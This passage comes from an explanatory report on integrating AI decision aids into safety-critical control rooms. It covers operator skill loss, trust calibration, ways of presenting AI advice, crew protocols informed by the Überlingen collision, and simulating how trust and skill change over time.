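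Results for people who are still learning are more worrying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI help. The AI group did better during practice but solved fewer problems than the others once the help was removed. The kind of help also matters. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 school students. Those who practised with a chatbot that could supply answers scored 17% worse in a later exam than students without AI, but there was no such drop among students whose AI tutor made them work on the problem.

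These studies suggest that new operators, who have not yet learned to diagnose a leak, are at greater risk than experienced ones, but the studies can't be used to estimate how quickly reactor operators would lose skill. For experienced operators, three months with an AI is also short compared with a career.

### Allocating one task: diagnosing a leak

A team that has to decide how far to automate leak diagnosis can start with the time available. If a leak could cause serious damage within seconds, the response must be automatic. Bainbridge adds that if this is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can shut down automatically and the crew can diagnose the leak afterwards. The choice is harder for slower leaks, where the crew has minutes or hours and might isolate the wrong pipe. The team then has roughly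 four options:

- Gather the readings on one screen. The crew still practises the whole diagnosis, but it may be slow when there is a lot else to do. The screen must show how much water the automatic controllers are adding, because they can hide a leak by keeping the level constant.
- List several possible causes with the evidence for each. This makes the crew less likely to overlook a cause, and it still has to decide between them, which takes time.
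- Name one cause. This is probably the fastest option in routine cases, but the crew may stop looking for alternatives.
- Choose the response or carry it out. This makes sense if time is short or the action is easy to reverse. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, found that high automation and automation that needs the operator's consent had the best combined results in a simulated steam generator task. A good combined score can still hide poor performance in rare failures.

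For a slow leak, a list of causes is a reasonable default, because it gives much of the help and leaves the crew with the part of the diagnosis that most needs practice. A team that wants to go further should estimate whether the gain in routine cases outweighs the loss when the aid is wrong. Let *q* be the share of leaks that the aid misdiagnoses, *G* the fall in the crew's error rate when the aid is right, *L* the rise when it is wrong, and *h* how many times more harm an error does in those unusual leaks. The aid reduces expected harm if

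(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *h* × *L*

Suppose correct advice cuts the crew's error rate from 10% to 1%, so *G* is 0.09. In leaks that the aid misdiagnoses, suppose a crew would be wrong 30% of the time without the aid and 60% of the time with it, so *L* is 0.30. If errors in those leaks do ten times as much harm as errors in other leaks, the aid is worth having as long as it is wrong in less than 2.9% of cases, so an aid that is wrong in 2% of cases would be worth having.

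Now suppose that after some years the crew has lost practice, and wrong advice from the aid leads it to a wrong diagnosis 80% of the time. *L* rises to 0.50 and the limit falls to 1.8%, so the same aid does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and *L* is hard to estimate without simulator sessions in which the aid is deliberately wrong. But the example shows why a plant has to revisit this decision as the crew's skills change.

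The plant can slow the loss by making sure crews still diagnose leaks themselves. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. For diagnosis, the crew could handle some minor leaks with the aid's answer hidden. An engineer who can see the answer would step in if the crew were about to make a dangerous mistake. New operators should learn to diagnose leaks before they get the aid.

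Real leaks are too rare to provide enough practice, so crews have to get most of it from simulators. A simple simulator is enough to teach how the process behaves, but still pictures of the control panel are not, because crews recognise a leak by how readings change over time. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, but they can use faults that the crew has never seen and teach general ways of narrowing down a cause.

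Managers should record the results of unaided exercises separately. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's scores while using AI were higher than their later scores without it. In the plant with 12 leaks a year, two unaided simulator leaks per crew per year would match the number each crew diagnosed before the AI arrived. Crews expect faults in a simulator, though, so some of the leaks should occur in exercises presented as being about something else.

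## Presenting AI advice so that operators check it when they should

When an AI diagnoses a leak, the crew has to decide how much to trust the diagnosis. The aid saves no time if the crew repeats the whole diagnosis, but a crew that checks nothing will eventually isolate the wrong pipe. The way designers present the advice affects how much the crew checks and whether it checks the right cases.

### Trust and trustworthiness

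Engineers can measure how trustworthy a leak-diagnosis aid is before any operator has seen it, by testing how often it is right and on which kinds of leak. Trust calibration is the match between the operator's trust in the aid and this performance. Operators who trust an aid too much tend to over-rely on it, accepting its output without the checking that its error rate warrants, while those who trust it too little reject advice that would have helped them. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) calls these mismatches misuse and disuse.

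If an aid diagnoses common leaks well and unusual ones badly, no single level of trust suits both. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes cooperative tasks, in which the user decides each time how much to use the advice, from delegative tasks, in which the user decides whether to trust the system as a whole. Diagnosing leaks with an aid is a cooperative task. At Swissgrid, the operators' task changed from cooperative to delegative when the Optimizer went from giving advice to being an autopilot.

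A questionnaire can measure trust but not whether operators follow the right advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), on tools for spotting cyberattacks on drones, therefore also records people's decisions before and after they see the AI's output. Two ratios summarise the result:

- Of the cases in which the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the operator switched to the AI's answer.
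- Of the cases in which the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the operator kept the original answer.

Suppose a crew diagnoses 40 simulated leaks, and the aid is right on 30 of them. On those 30, the crew is wrong at first on eight and switches to the aid's answer on six, so the first ratio is 75%. On the other ten, the crew is right at first on seven but keeps its answer on only two, so the second ratio is 29%. The crew ends up with 30 correct diagnoses, compared with 29 without the aid. These totals don't show that the aid corrected six mistakes and caused five.

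### How trust changes with experience

Trust starts to form before anyone uses the system. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis, bases this conclusion on only three interviews, but it is consistent with the experience at Swissgrid, where operators were sceptical from the start. Once operators use the system, their trust depends on what they see it do, which can lead them to trust it too much or too little.

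Suppose an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and each operator sees 20 pieces of advice in the first few months. About 82% of operators (0.99²⁰) will see no errors and may conclude that the aid is always right. The other 18% will see at least one, so in their experience the aid is wrong at least 5% of the time, and they may reject a good aid. An error that is obvious to the operator probably reduces trust the most, because the operator then doubts the aid's answers to harder questions.

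Both opinions can reinforce themselves, because operators who ignore the aid do not see when it is right, and those who accept all its advice do not notice when it is wrong. Managers can weaken this feedback by showing operators the aid's whole record, including cases in which nobody followed its advice.

Operators also have a good reason to check a reliable aid less. A check is worth making if

*q* × *d* × *H* > *c*

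where *q* is the aid's error rate, *d* the chance that the check reveals an error, *H* the harm this would prevent and *c* the cost of the check. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the harm at stake must be ten times as great to justify the same check. The trouble is that habits formed on routine advice can carry over to the few cases where *H* is very large. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues from aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts who use highly accurate systems verify less, consider fewer hypotheses and become less likely to detect errors.

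In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, many of them students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right in either 65% or 90% of missions. People with the better aid decided faster and more accurately overall, but were also more likely to accept its wrong advice. Over-reliance can therefore grow while results improve. For example, if an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and operators catch 80% of its errors, two errors per 100 cases get through. If a better aid is wrong in 1% of cases and operators catch only 10% of its errors, 0.9 per 100 get through. The second arrangement is safer on average, but the plant has almost no protection when the aid is wrong.

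### Showing what the automation is doing

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) explains that transparency has two nearly opposite meanings in engineering. Operators can "see through" automation so unobtrusive that it seems absent, or "see into" automation that displays what it is doing and why. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about the unobtrusive kind. Boeing deliberately kept MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, in the background. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, and 346 people died. Hiding automation demands less of operators' attention, but is reasonable only if the automation fails safely.

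Designers can help operators understand automation by showing its effect on the plant or by explaining how it works. An operator looking for a hidden leak needs to see how much water an automatic controller is adding much more than how it calculates the valve position.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, they made the automation of individual components visible, including controllers, protections and interlocks (devices that block an action until it is safe). Crews performed better with this information, and van de Merwe and colleagues' review reports shorter response times. In the third experiment, automation took over executing procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the researchers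 did not find the same benefits.

An AI that runs a procedure is more like the automation in the third experiment, so the first two only weakly support giving it a transparency display. But the third experiment does not establish that such displays are useless. A separate screen for the agent's activity gives the crew one more place to look, and the same information might help more next to the valves and pumps concerned. Experiments with whole crews also tend to be small, so this one could have missed a modest benefit.

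Results from other fields are more favourable. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, over half of them military and only one nuclear. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an AI's proposals or supervised it. For automated ships avoiding collisions, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* likewise reports effects on awareness and performance, but not on workload. Skraaning and colleagues are more sceptical of the evidence for the most widely used design model, which adds the automation's reasoning and then its predictions to a display of its goals. Designers have put different information at the same level of the model, so it is hard to say what the experiments tested.

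### Whether explanations improve judgement

The main objection to explanations is that they make advice more convincing whether or not it is right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses did not reliably recognise wrong AI predictions. The researchers think this happened because the AI changed how the nurses reasoned about patients, not because the nurses were lazy. If so, telling operators to try harder would not help much.

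Gegoff and colleagues' results support part of the objection. Half of their participants saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, and the other half also saw how the aid had calculated them. The extra information made decisions faster and more accurate and lowered the workload. It also made people less likely to reject good advice from the less reliable aid, but it did not reduce misuse of the more reliable one. This last result matters most for control rooms, because any aid that a regulator would allow near a reactor will be right most of the time.

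Explanations seem to help when they make an error easier to find. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. A leak aid's explanation that humidity is high near pipe 3 will sound convincing even if the humidity sensor has drifted. If the aid also shows that the drain under pipe 3 is dry, the crew has a reason to doubt the diagnosis and can act on that doubt within seconds. Designers should therefore test explanations on wrong advice, as well as asking whether operators like them.

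### One recommendation or several: GridOptions

GridOptions, which TenneT uses in a Dutch grid control room, gives operators several plans to choose from for relieving congestion, when more power would flow through a line than is safe. Operators can often relieve a line by changing the connections inside substations, which reroutes power and costs almost nothing, but there are too many combinations to try by hand.

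*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations. The program calculates the next day's flows under every permitted arrangement, including what would happen if any one component failed. It then looks for plans with different trade-offs. For example, one may reduce the load most while another needs fewer switching operations. It groups similar plans and keeps the best of each group, so the final 20 to 30 differ in substance. The operator sees a table of the highest load in each hour under each plan, and can open the details for individual lines and switches. Fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

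The designers found that a new set of plans every day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The first version in the control room therefore used a fixed shortlist, and the program recalculated the effect of each plan for the coming day. The designers meant to revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. However, the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

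In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who are senior operators. All eight completed the 11 set tasks, four of them without any difficulty. Their trust score was a moderate 69 out of 100. The three who also rated usability and workload gave the tool excellent marks on both. These three sometimes skipped the last screen, which shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time, but an operator who does so would not notice a wrong entry there.

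None of the GridOptions test sessions included poor advice or a stressful situation, so the evaluation shows that operators can use the tool but doesn't show whether they would catch its errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommends testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. For GridOptions, evaluators could hide a flaw in the most attractive plan and count how many operators choose that plan.

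Offering operators a choice of plans, with evidence for and against each, is meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. That is plausible when the error is in a single plan, but it gives no protection when the forecast behind all the plans is wrong. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched TenneT's operators for two half-shifts and saw one of them deal with an overload that the forecast had not predicted. The operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, found neither sufficient, and isolated part of the grid as a stopgap, which left that part without a backup. The operator found the cause only later, when it emerged that a power producer had declared an output of 0 megawatts but was generating 70. More plans based on the same forecast would not have revealed this, but an automatic comparison of declared and measured output might have.

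The right number of options also depends on the time available. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose that operators explore several weather scenarios the day before, prepare a staggered set of plans during the day, and get a single plan when a line fails. They also want operators to be able to fix part of a plan and have the AI recalculate the rest, because GridOptions gives operators advice but cannot take suggestions from them. These proposals have not yet been tested.

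### Whether to show confidence

Many AI models can attach a probability to their advice. The probability is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 80% of the diagnoses marked "80%" are correct. Calibration is hard to check for rare events. In the plant with 12 leaks a year, engineers would need about 40 leaks, or more than three years of data, to have a good chance of noticing that diagnoses marked "90%" were correct only 75% of the time.

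Even a calibrated figure can lead to a bad decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, consider analysts who must either investigate or close each computer security alert. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss, and investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. The analyst should therefore investigate if

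*p* ≥ *C*_false ÷ (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, investigating an alert is the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An analyst who sees "attack: 20%" may well close the alert, even though 20% is well above that threshold.

In their simulation, which involved no human participants, showing uncalibrated confidence led to more missed attacks. The researchers assumed that analysts who saw uncalibrated figures would investigate only at 70% or above, and a stricter threshold on the same scores can never catch more attacks. Their proposed display also labels alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain, although the decision whether to investigate is closest near 9%. A control room display would do better to mark the cases near the point where the recommended action changes. It should also warn operators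 when the readings are unlike the data the AI learned from, since a drifting sensor can produce a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

### Before or after the operator's own judgement

If operators see the AI's answer first, they may look only for evidence that fits it. Designers can hold the answer back until the operator has entered a diagnosis. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" have the same purpose.

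In *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*, Kang, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, proposes "deliberate cognitive friction" for nuclear main control rooms, which means intentionally making it harder for operators to accept AI output automatically. The main design choice is when to show the AI's conclusion. The form and strength of the friction then vary with the state of the plant, the complexity of the information and the time left to act. Kang reports no test of the framework. An obvious risk is that the plant's software might estimate the time left from the AI's own diagnosis. If the AI mistook a large leak for a small one, the software would overestimate the time left and slow crews down when they needed to act quickly.

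Experiments in other settings give mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that forcing functions reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. It also cites a 373-participant study in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Answering first could also make operators defend a wrong diagnosis against good advice, so a test should report both ratios from the 40-leak example.

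The burden on operators is just as uncertain. In earlier research reviewed in the study of execution plans, people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes an office experiment in which a tool highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. A medium amount of friction made employees examine the text more closely without slowing them down much. This result may not apply in control rooms, where operators may have to check advice while alarms are sounding.

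A rough calculation shows when it might be worth delaying the AI's advice until operators have given their own answer. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and answering first raises the share of its errors that operators catch from 40% to 70%. This prevents 0.6 errors per 100 decisions. If answering first adds two minutes to each decision, it takes 200 extra minutes per 100 decisions, or about five and a half hours for each error prevented. That time is well spent when operators are planning the next day's grid. During an overload, every extra minute leaves the grid at risk, so the AI should probably give its answer at once.

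### Easy checks and compulsory checks

TenneT's operators already do a lot of checking voluntarily, because they bear the responsibility. Koster saw them compare forecasts with live measurements, market prices and maintenance schedules before deciding. The information was spread over many programs, so comparing it took a lot of time and mental effort. In the most urgent moments, operators sometimes watched only the bars showing how heavily the lines were loaded. A compulsory check would add to their work, while a screen that put the forecast next to the measurement would reduce it.

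Making checks easier is therefore the better first step. Designers can show the relevant readings next to a diagnosis, mark those that conflict, and let the operator change an assumption to see whether the answer changes. They should also show the AI's complete reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people who saw part of the AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and those who saw the whole solution did better still.

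Compulsory checks make sense for actions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, provided there is time. An "Are you sure?" box is a poor check because operators can click it without looking at anything. Before the crew isolates a pipe, the system could instead require a reading from an instrument that the AI did not use. Engineers should also record how long each check takes. If the instrument is across the room and most entries take two seconds, operators are probably not reading it.

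## Writing team protocols for a crew that includes an AI

A rule that the crew must take a separate reading before isolating a pipe helps only if someone is assigned to take it. A crew working with an AI therefore needs a protocol, a short set of agreed rules for who acts on the AI's advice, who checks it, and how the work continues when the AI is wrong or switched off.

### What team members need from one another

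Klein, Woods and colleagues observe in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that in most joint work the agreement to cooperate is tacit. Partners rely on subtle signals to show that they are still taking part. They may also develop elaborate ways to confirm that they have received a signal, say how they understood it and show that they are ready for what follows. Nuclear crews do much of this out loud. When a supervisor orders an operator to close a valve, the operator repeats the order before touching the control, so the supervisor can correct any misunderstanding.

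The US National Academies draw on this research to list what teams of people and machines need. Members must be able to predict and redirect one another and maintain common ground, the shared knowledge that lets them coordinate. They have to see what the others are doing to keep that knowledge up to date. Engineers who design for interdependence ask what each member must see, predict and redirect at each step of a task. A leak-diagnosis aid meets some of these needs better than others.

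A good aid shows the crew its diagnosis and the readings behind it, but it often has no information about what the crew is doing. A colleague would hear the supervisor reject a diagnosis, but the aid may keep suggesting it. If an operator closes a valve and the pressure drops, the aid may report a second leak. Someone has to enter the crew's decisions into the aid, or the control system has to pass them on.

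Operators can predict a colleague who trained on the same procedures more easily than an AI whose answer changes with a small change in the readings. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) consider a hypothetical airport where an AI recommends a landing order for aircraft. The order might change too often for a controller to use, or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, the controller might ignore the AI or accept its order without understanding it. One remedy is hysteresis, which is also used to stop alarms from chattering. It would keep the recommendation the same until there is a clear reason to change it.

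AI aids are usually weakest at being redirected. An operator can tell a colleague to stop looking at pipe 3 and check the drain, but with many aids the operator can only accept the advice, ignore it or switch the aid off. Colleagues also object when they see a mistake, but an aid that only answers questions will not interrupt a supervisor who is about to isolate the wrong pipe.

### How air traffic controllers learn what to trust

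Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers use their current tools. They watched controllers at work in two UK operations rooms, sat in on simulator training, and talked to 12 controllers and to instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents that could manage aircraft.

The controllers' trust in a tool depended on the situation. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time and had learned from being caught out when to be careful. Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for the boundaries between where a tool is reliable and where it is not. A controller who knows these boundaries can work safely with a tool that is unreliable in places.

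Controllers learn how their tools behave partly from one another. They work in "watches", groups that share a shift pattern, and colleagues on a watch exchange tips about the tools, so different watches use the same equipment in slightly different ways. Controllers also learn how far to trust each other's skills. Before an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, the two controllers agree on its heading and altitude, and controllers consider it bad work to deliver the aircraft any other way. The receiving controller can then plan without watching how the colleague does the job.

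Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI agents need not be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise where they are unreliable. Controllers would need training in an agent's weaknesses, and explanations that connect its behaviour to the circumstances. A software update could change those weaknesses overnight and make months of experience misleading. Whoever installs the update should tell operators which situations the agent now handles differently, not just give them a version number.

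The study describes how controllers decide what to trust but does not measure how often they are right. A controller who dismisses a real conflict as spurious may never discover the mistake if luck prevents an accident. A whole watch could share the same mistaken belief, so watches should compare their beliefs about which alerts to trust. The controllers also discussed only tools that give warnings and predictions, and an agent that issues instructions might be harder to learn.

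### The Überlingen collision

The controller, the two crews and their collision-avoidance systems were all working to prevent the same collision over Überlingen on 1 July 2002, without information about what the others were doing. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, describes how the Zurich control centre had lost several safeguards before the aircraft came near each other.

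Two controllers were on night duty, but one went to rest at about 21:15 (all times are UTC), a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the layout of the airspace sectors and had put the radar system into a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert from the screens. The remaining controller did not know this, and nothing on the screen indicated it. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to other centres, and the backup telephone system developed a fault.

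Neither controller had expected that a delayed Airbus would then need guidance into Friedrichshafen. The controller had to handle it from a second workstation, which used a different radio frequency and showed the radar picture at a different scale. The controller also tried seven times to phone the airport. Meanwhile, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were heading for the same point at 36,000 feet.

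The controller had to tell the Tupolev to descend no later than 21:33:49 to keep the two aircraft the required distance apart. The missing visual alert would have appeared almost 50 seconds before that. A conflict alert appeared at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre at 21:33:24. Controllers there started telephoning Zurich 12 seconds later but could not get through in eleven attempts. Nobody had told them about the work on the telephones. If the first call had connected, the Zurich controller would have had over a minute more to act. Karlsruhe could have tried the emergency radio frequency, but the rules required its controllers to coordinate with Zurich first. BFU judged that a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

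| Time | What happened | What someone did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system, warned both crews of nearby traffic | The controller received no TCAS information |
| 21:34:49 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | TCAS received no information about the instruction |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both aircraft began to descend | The controller did not know that TCAS had given instructions |
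| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounded once in Zurich | Nobody in the control room noticed it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeated the instruction, then placed the Boeing to the Tupolev's right | The Boeing was on the left and already descending |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" | The controller was dealing with the Airbus and did not hear |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet | |

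In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot mentioned it again eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and gone back to the Airbus.

The controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the first TCAS instructions would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, so they never met the conditions for a reversal.

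### Which instruction pilots follow now

Before the accident, the rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control and looking out of the window as the most important protections against collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and the international rules left the choice to the pilot. The Tupolev's crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

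In October 2002 BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller gives them a conflicting instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, later adopted this rule. Under it, pilots must respond to a TCAS instruction at once unless that would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They report the manoeuvre as soon as they can, and the controller then stops directing the aircraft until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance.

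TCAS has priority for reasons that do not apply to most AI aids. It issues an instruction only when the ordinary separation of aircraft has failed, typically about half a minute before a possible collision, so there is no time to consult anyone. It recalculates the danger every second, whereas the controller's radar picture in Zurich updated every 12 seconds. It also coordinates with the TCAS in the other aircraft, so a crew that disobeys undermines the other crew's manoeuvre too. A crew has no comparable reason to obey a leak aid that learned from old records and uses the plant's ordinary sensors. A control room can still copy the practice of settling in advance which instruction takes priority and making sure that everyone gives the same answer.

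### Acting on advice and checking it

Suppose a nuclear crew has a supervisor and two operators, and the leak aid cannot operate the valves. The supervisor alone decides whether to act on a diagnosis and announces the decision aloud, for example "The aid indicates pipe 3; we are preparing to isolate pipe 3." The first operator repeats the announcement, prepares the valves and enters the decision into the aid. From then on, the aid marks any new diagnosis as a change, so that it cannot replace the one the crew is acting on without notice.

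The second operator checks the diagnosis against data that the aid does not use. If a drifting humidity sensor has misled the aid, a checker who looks at the aid's screen will probably be misled too, and the log will contain two signatures based on the same evidence. A checker who instead reads the flow in the drain under pipe 3 may find it dry, which would be evidence against the aid's diagnosis. Checking the aid's screen can still reveal that a colleague has misread "3" as "8", but it is unlikely to reveal an error in the aid's data, so counting the two people as independent would overstate the protection.

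Similarly, BFU found that the controller's second instruction strengthened the Tupolev crew's belief that descending was right, although it came from the same person with the same outdated radar picture. Karlsruhe, with its own radar display and alert, had noticed the danger much earlier but could not reach anyone who could act on it. The copilot had separate information and could speak to the captain directly, but had no authority. The protocol should therefore give the checker a direct line to the supervisor and the right to stop an action until the supervisor has answered the objection. The checker should also write down the drain reading before looking at the diagnosis, to avoid being influenced by it.

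### When the AI and the procedure disagree

An automatic safety system takes priority over the AI's advice. If the reactor's protection system starts emergency cooling, nobody should stop it just because the leak aid classifies the leak as small. The crew stops the cooling only under the conditions in its emergency procedures.

Below that level, the written procedure should normally take priority over the aid. The procedure may not always be more accurate, but the crew has trained with it and other people can predict what the crew will do. Meanwhile, the second operator looks for the reason for the disagreement. The aid may have detected that the crew is using the wrong procedure, which the procedure itself cannot reveal. If a separate reading supports the aid, the supervisor can leave the procedure under the plant's existing rules, and tells the crew why.

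The crew should never mix steps from two plans. Suppose the procedure calls for isolating pipe 1 and using pipe 3 for cooling, while the aid recommends the reverse. If one operator follows the procedure and another follows the aid, they could shut both pipes and leave the reactor without that source of cooling. Either plan alone might have been safe, as at Überlingen. So when the supervisor changes the plan, everyone stops and repeats the new plan back before continuing.

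If crews must always follow the procedure over the AI's advice, they will sometimes ignore good advice. Managers should record each disagreement between the two and check afterwards which was right. If the AI is regularly right about one kind of leak, managers can revise the procedure for it instead of encouraging crews to depart from the procedure case by case.

### Handing over the AI's state

In Zurich, a memorandum announced that controllers would have to work in fallback mode but did not state that they would lose the visual alert. The two controllers had not read the written instructions, and the spoken briefings did not cover the effect on the radar system. BFU found that several of the centre's controllers knew too little about working in this mode. FlightGlobal's report on the inquiry, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, records that Skyguide,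 the Swiss company in charge, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

A handover should therefore describe what the next crew can no longer do. "The aid will not detect leaks in the auxiliary building" is more useful than "Server 2 is in fallback mode." At the desk, with the aid's screen in view, the outgoing crew should cover these points:

- which functions of the aid are working, and which sensors it has lost
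- what it is advising now, and which advice the crew has rejected and why
- where it has recently been wrong, and what the last update changed
- what work on the aid is due during the shift, and who can stop that work.

The incoming supervisor then says what the crew will do differently as a result. If the supervisor says "nothing" even though the aid has lost half its sensors, the outgoing crew can correct the misunderstanding. The crew also needs to know the names and tasks of any extra people in the room. In the Zurich control room, colleagues assigned to support the work were present, but nobody had told the controller what they were there for.

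### Working without the AI

Operators must be able to switch the aid off without asking permission, and the screen must clearly show when the aid has stopped. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that controllers' workstations indicate when the conflict alert is unavailable, and that the audible alert continue until the controller acknowledges it.

When the aid is out of service, someone has to take over its task. Zurich sensibly increased the minimum distance between aircraft from five to seven nautical miles in fallback mode, but nobody took over the visual alert's task of flagging conflicts that the controller had overlooked. A crew without its leak aid could have one operator compare the main water levels and flows at set intervals, and postpone other work that needs that operator. If the outage is planned, technicians should test the backup before they switch off the main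 system, and managers should arrange extra staff beforehand.

Someone should also announce when the aid is back in service. Zurich's main telephone lines were working again at 21:34:37, and four calls came in before the collision, three of them from Karlsruhe. The controller answered none of them. BFU considers it very probable that the calls went unanswered because nobody had reported that the lines were working again. Likewise, a crew that believes an aid is still under repair may ignore a correct diagnosis from it. Before relying on the aid again, the crew should confirm that its readings are current and enter what happened while it was out of service.

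### Whether checks take too long in an emergency

Checks take time, and crews have the least time in an emergency. BFU opposes checking TCAS advisories because pilots should start to respond within five seconds, and a discussion with the controller could leave too little time to avoid a collision. When a plant response must come within seconds, engineers likewise must do the checking beforehand, through design and testing. Crews should not take a dangerous action solely on the advice of an aid that has not passed such checks, however urgent the action seems.

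With a slower leak, the crew can often check while it prepares to act. Suppose it takes four minutes to get a worker to the valve and one minute to read the drain. If the crew does both at once, the check causes no delay unless it reveals a disagreement, in which case the supervisor can radio the worker to wait. This only works if the second operator is free, and a crew also dealing with an alarm flood may have nobody to spare. The protocol should list which checks the crew drops first, and keep the separate reading for actions that are hard to reverse.

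The protocol should also limit how long anyone spends on a check or a call that is not working. The Zurich controller's repeated attempts to telephone Friedrichshafen took up attention that the other two aircraft needed. The controller also saw no reason to call the resting colleague, and BFU notes that doing so would have meant overcoming a psychological barrier. An overloaded person has trouble judging the overload, so the protocol should specify when to call for help. For example, it could require the crew to call another operator whenever the aid is off and a second important system fails, even if everyone feels able to cope.

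## Simulating how alarms, trust and skill change over months

In the months after a team protocol takes effect, operators learn which alerts to ignore, lose practice at tasks that the AI has taken over and pick up one another's habits. These changes affect each other after delays, so their combined result is hard to work out without a simulation, which calculates what follows from stated assumptions. The two common kinds are system dynamics, which tracks totals and averages such as a crew's overall skill, and agent-based simulation, which tracks individual people and machines.

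### Stocks, flows and delays

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or drain away, and flows, the rates at which they do so. A crew's skill at diagnosing leaks is a stock that practice adds to and forgetting drains. Suppose skill starts at 100 points, the crew forgets 5% of its current skill each month, and practice adds 5 points a month, so the level stays constant. Then an AI takes over most diagnoses, and practice adds only 2.5 points a month. Skill will eventually settle at 50, where forgetting and practice balance again. But it is still at 93 after three months and 77 after a year, so a manager who reviews the AI after three months will see little loss. These numbers are invented, but any stock that drains slowly causes a similar delay.

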